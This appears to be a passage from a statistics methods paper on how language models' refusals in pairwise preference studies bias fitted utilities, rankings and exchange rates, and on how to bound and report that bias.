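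Refusals that involve i or j are straightforward. The gap in favor of i always grows when i wins its refused comparisons and j loses its own, and always shrinks in the opposite case. Refusals between two other outcomes can also matter, because they change the indirect comparisons between i and j. A search for the smallest possible gap could go as follows:

1. Fit the utilities with each refusal counted as half a vote for each option. This keeps the number of results per pair fixed in the later steps.
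2. For every refused pair, calculate from the slope of the fit whether giving the refusals to one option or the other would shrink the gap between i and j.
3. Assign the refusals accordingly and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The same search with the opposite assignments looks for the largest gap.

Huang and colleagues use a similar shortcut to test whether removing a few votes would change a ranking. Their main example is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one. Testing every small set of votes would take too long, so they estimate each vote's influence with a linear approximation, remove the most influential votes and refit the ranking model exactly. This takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. They found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which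 model ranked first.

The method refits the model after removing the votes, so any reversal it finds is real, though it can miss others. The same is true of the search over refusals. The result also shows that a low overall refusal rate does not guarantee a stable ranking. If the top two outcomes are nearly tied, a handful of withheld answers could reverse their order.

In a sparse design, the uncertainty adds up along chains of comparisons. Suppose the only link between x and z is through y. In 20 runs on each pair, the model picks x over y 10 times, y over x 5 times and refuses 5 times, and the counts for y over z are the same. Dropping the refusals gives each step a gap of 0.69 and the whole chain a gap of 1.39. But the gap at each step could be anywhere from 0 to 1.10, and the gap for the whole chain from 0 to 2.20.

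These calculations hold the set of questions fixed. Without the refusals, an adaptive algorithm might have chosen different questions, and the calculations can't show how the model would have answered those.

### Outcomes that win everything

An outcome that wins or loses every comparison has no finite Bradley-Terry utility. If it wins them all, any finite utility predicts fewer wins than were observed, so a higher utility always fits better.

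Worst-case assignments of the refusals often make the utility gap infinite. If a model chooses x in 12 of 20 runs, never chooses y and refuses in 8, x's share could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.00, and the gap from 0.41 to infinity. The lower limit is still useful, because x leads y by at least 0.41 even if all 8 refusals are counted as choices of y.

Many programs avoid infinite estimates by adding a ridge penalty, which pulls all the utilities toward zero. *OSCAR* (2026) uses a ridge coefficient of 0.05 to rank six language models from 1,689 human votes. With a penalty, the upper limit depends on the coefficient the researcher chose. Suppose x beats y in all 20 runs and the penalty is the coefficient times the sum of the squared utilities. A coefficient of 0.05 gives a gap of 4.5 between their utilities, and a coefficient of 0.5 gives a gap of 2.6. Reporting the upper limit as infinite is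 better than presenting either number as a bound.

### Between the extremes

The worst-case bounds allow the withheld answers to be completely unlike the stated ones. A researcher who thinks they differ by less can describe the difference with a single number, δ:

log-odds of x among withheld answers = log-odds of x among stated answers + δ.

Medical statisticians use the same idea for patients who leave a clinical trial early. *How robust are findings of pairwise and network meta-analysis in the presence of missing participant outcome data?* defines the informative missingness odds ratio as the odds of an outcome among missing patients divided by the odds among observed ones. In a trial that measures improvement, a ratio above one means the patients who left were more likely to have improved than those who stayed. Here δ is the logarithm of that ratio, and δ = 0 corresponds to data missing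 at random.

*Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* notes that many ways of filling in missing data are special cases of this ratio. The table shows the results for the pair with 40 choices of x, 20 of y and 40 refusals.

| δ | Withheld answers for x | Share for x over all runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (all refusals to y) | 0% | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| −1.79 | 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
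| −0.69 (half votes, for this pair) | 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0 (dropping refusals) | 67% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 86% | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| +∞ (all refusals to x) | 100% | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The tipping point is the value of δ at which the conclusion changes. To draw level with y, x must win 50 of the 100 runs. It already has 40, so it needs 10 of the 40 withheld answers, or 25%. The odds of x would then be 1 to 3 among the withheld answers, compared with 2 to 1 among the stated ones. The stated odds are six times the withheld odds, so δ = −ln 6 = −1.79. If fewer than 25% of the withheld answers favor x, it falls behind y.

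We can also express the tipping point in terms of how often the model withholds each answer, which is easier to judge. By Bayes' rule, exp(δ) equals the odds of refusing when the answer is x divided by the odds of refusing when it is y. At the tipping point, the model would have named each option 50 times if it never refused, but it withheld 10 of its answers for x and 30 of its answers for y. Concluding that x leads therefore requires believing that the model is not withholding 20% of its answers for x and 60% of its answers for y.

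The same method works for a ranking. In the example of the two rescues, X has 203 wins and Y has 188, and the model refused 80 times to choose between them. X stays in first place if at least 33 of the 80 withheld answers, or about 41%, favor it. X won 75% of the stated answers for that choice, so the tipping point is at δ = −1.48.

A study with many pairs needs a rule for choosing each pair's δ. If the model withholds its choices of outcome k with probability ρ_k, whatever the alternative, then

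δ_ij = ln[ρ_i / (1 − ρ_i)] − ln[ρ_j / (1 − ρ_j)].

The researcher can therefore vary one number per outcome, or one per group of outcomes, such as all the rescues in one country. For each setting, the software divides each pair's refusals between the two outcomes in the proportions that setting implies, then refits the utilities. If a pair has no stated answers, the fit to the other pairs can supply the starting log-odds.

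### Choosing a plausible range

The stated answers and refusal counts cannot show how large δ is. *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta-analysis* makes this point about clinical trials and recommends, ideally, asking experts for likely values. Doctors often know why patients leave a trial, but it is less clear who could make a similar judgment about a language model, though its developers may know which answers they trained it to avoid.

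Earlier results suggest roughly how large δ could be. In the Vienna survey, the fitted refusal odds for one answer were between 4.8 and 25.3 times those for the other, depending on the pair. These ratios correspond to absolute values of δ between 1.6 and 3.2, so a tipping point of −1.79 could be reached, although the figures depend on how the researchers numbered the statements. On the Japanese medical questions without images, GPT-5's forced guesses imply a δ of about −1.7 for the odds of a right answer. That figure comes from comparing different questions, so it is weaker evidence about the answers withheld on a single pair.

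A researcher can also give δ a probability distribution instead of a fixed range. If δ for the pair with 40 refusals follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of x's share rises from about 6 percentage points to 11. Ignoring sampling error, x loses its lead in 4% of cases, or in 19% if the standard deviation is 2. Collecting 10,000 runs instead of 100 would nearly eliminate the sampling error, but the standard error would still be about 9 points with a standard deviation of 1 for δ.

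Better still, researchers can ask the model again. Survey statisticians sometimes use double sampling, in which they try harder to reach a random sample of the people who did not respond. Coppock et al. (2017) point out that researchers have rarely connected this method with worst-case bounds. The two work well together because bounds are then needed only for those who still don't respond.

For the same pair, suppose a researcher picks 20 of the 40 refusals at random and presses the model for an answer. The model chooses x in 6, chooses y in 9 and refuses again in 5. Between 30% and 55% of the withheld answers then favor x, depending on how the 5 remaining refusals are counted. This narrows the range for x's share of all runs from 0.40–0.80 to 0.52–0.62, which is entirely above 0.5. However, with only 20 follow-ups, the lower limit has a standard error of at least 0.04, so x's true share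 could still be below 0.5. The method also assumes that pressing the model does not change which option it names.

When no follow-up is possible, reporting the tipping point and letting readers judge it is more honest than defending a narrow range for δ. Researchers who do use a range should choose it before they see which values reverse the result.

### Errors in exchange rates

Even small errors in utility can have a large effect on exchange rates. If two of the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fit, U(N) = a ln N + b, have the same slope a, then N₁ units of the first good have the same utility as N₂ units of the second when

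N₁ / N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a ).

An error of e in the difference b₂ − b₁ therefore multiplies the exchange rate by exp(e/a). An error of 0.5 changes the rate by a factor of 1.6 if the slope is 1, and 2.7 if the slope is 0.5. Shallow slopes magnify errors because the quantity has to change a lot to make up for a small difference in utility. In the chain from x to z, where the gap could be from 0 to 2.20, a slope of 1 gives exchange rates from 1 to 9, while dropping the refusals gives a rate of 4.

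The reported exchange rate for GPT-4o is about ten American lives to one Japanese life. If GPT-4o actually valued American and Japanese lives equally, the fitted difference between the countries would be wrong by a ln 10, or 2.30 times the slope a. Mazeika and colleagues don't give the slopes, so the table uses two possible values. It shows the range of exchange rates that the withheld answers would allow if the rate of ten came from direct comparisons between equal numbers of lives, fitted with a Bradley-Terry model.

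| Refusal rate on these comparisons | Range if a = 1 | Range if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2 to 10.2 | 8.5 to 10.5 |
| 10% | 4.5 to 11.2 | 4.7 to 13.1 |
| 30% | 1.8 to 14.7 | 1.3 to 24.5 |
| 45% | 1.0 to 19.0 | 0.5 to 43.1 |

If GPT-4o refused 2% of these comparisons, its withheld answers could hardly affect the conclusion. If it refused 10%, they could halve the rate, but American lives would still count for much less than Japanese ones. The true rate could be one to one only if GPT-4o refused at least 45% of the comparisons with a slope of 1, or at least 34% with a slope of 0.5, and every withheld answer favored the American lives.

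More moderate assumptions give smaller changes. With a slope of 1, a refusal rate of 30% and a δ of 1.79 in favor of the American lives, the exchange rate would fall from 10 to 4.7, instead of the 1.8 in the worst case.

This calculation shows how much bias would produce the reported rate from equal values, but it is not evidence that such bias occurred. Mazeika and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o refused these questions, and refusals may have been rare because the prompt asked for only "A" or "B". Their fit also uses comparisons between lives and other outcomes, where selective refusal could have a different effect. The exact figures would differ because their fit is Thurstonian.

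Their analysis expresses every country's rate relative to Japan, so an error in the utility of Japanese lives would change all the other rates in the chart by the same factor. It also fits a separate slope to each good, so the exchange rate depends on the quantity. If one slope is 1.0 and the other is wrong by 0.1, the error has no effect at one life but doubles or halves the rate at 1,000 lives.

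Mazeika and colleagues leave out goods whose fitted curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. A typical error at that limit is about 0.22, which would change the rate by a factor of 1.25 if the slope is 1. The filter removes goods with irregular utilities, but it would not remove a good whose utilities were all too low by the same amount, because the curve would keep its shape.

### What a study should report

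Readers can work out most of these results themselves if a study publishes its counts. At a minimum, it should include:

- **Refusals per pair,** for each order and wording of the question, with unparseable replies counted separately.
- **Refusals per outcome,** so that readers can see whether they cluster on the outcomes behind the main claims.
- **The main results under each treatment,** including dropping refusals, half votes and a tie model.
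- **Worst-case bounds** for the main gaps, ranks and exchange rates.
- **The tipping point** for each main conclusion, both as a value of δ and as the refusal rates it implies for the two answers.

A model that refuses 2% of all questions might refuse 80% of those that compare two nationalities, so a claim about nationalities depends on the refusal rate for those questions, not the average. Refusals can also be a finding in themselves. Kashif and colleagues used language models to judge replies for bias, and one judge sometimes described a refusal as a harm because it denied the user a service. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans and North Koreans. Because it read one reply at a time, it couldn't detect that the model refused more often for one group, a difference that counts per group show.

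*Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods* recommends at least two extra analyses in every meta-analysis of clinical trials. One assumes that all the missing patients did well in the treatment group and badly in the control group, and the other assumes the reverse. The equivalent in a preference study is to count every refusal to choose between two groups of outcomes as a choice for one group, refit the utilities, and then repeat this for the other group.

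*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), for example, reports test accuracy this way. One of its analyses covers all 1,273 questions and counts every failed first call as wrong, even if a retry succeeded. Another compares two systems only on the questions that both answered validly. A third leaves out 108 questions that may have depended on a missing image. The paper states that the team identified these questions after reviewing the results, so readers can see which decisions the researchers made in advance.

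When two treatments of refusals give different results, researchers should find out why before they interpret the difference. Kashif and colleagues scored replies with HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words. Replies about North Koreans had 0.79 times the average score of replies about Americans when they left refusals out, but 1.18 times when they included them, which reversed which group received the more offensive replies. This happened because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t" and then matched "can" to a dictionary entry, so every refusal containing "I can't" counted as offensive. After they removed that entry, the ratio with refusals included was 0.77.
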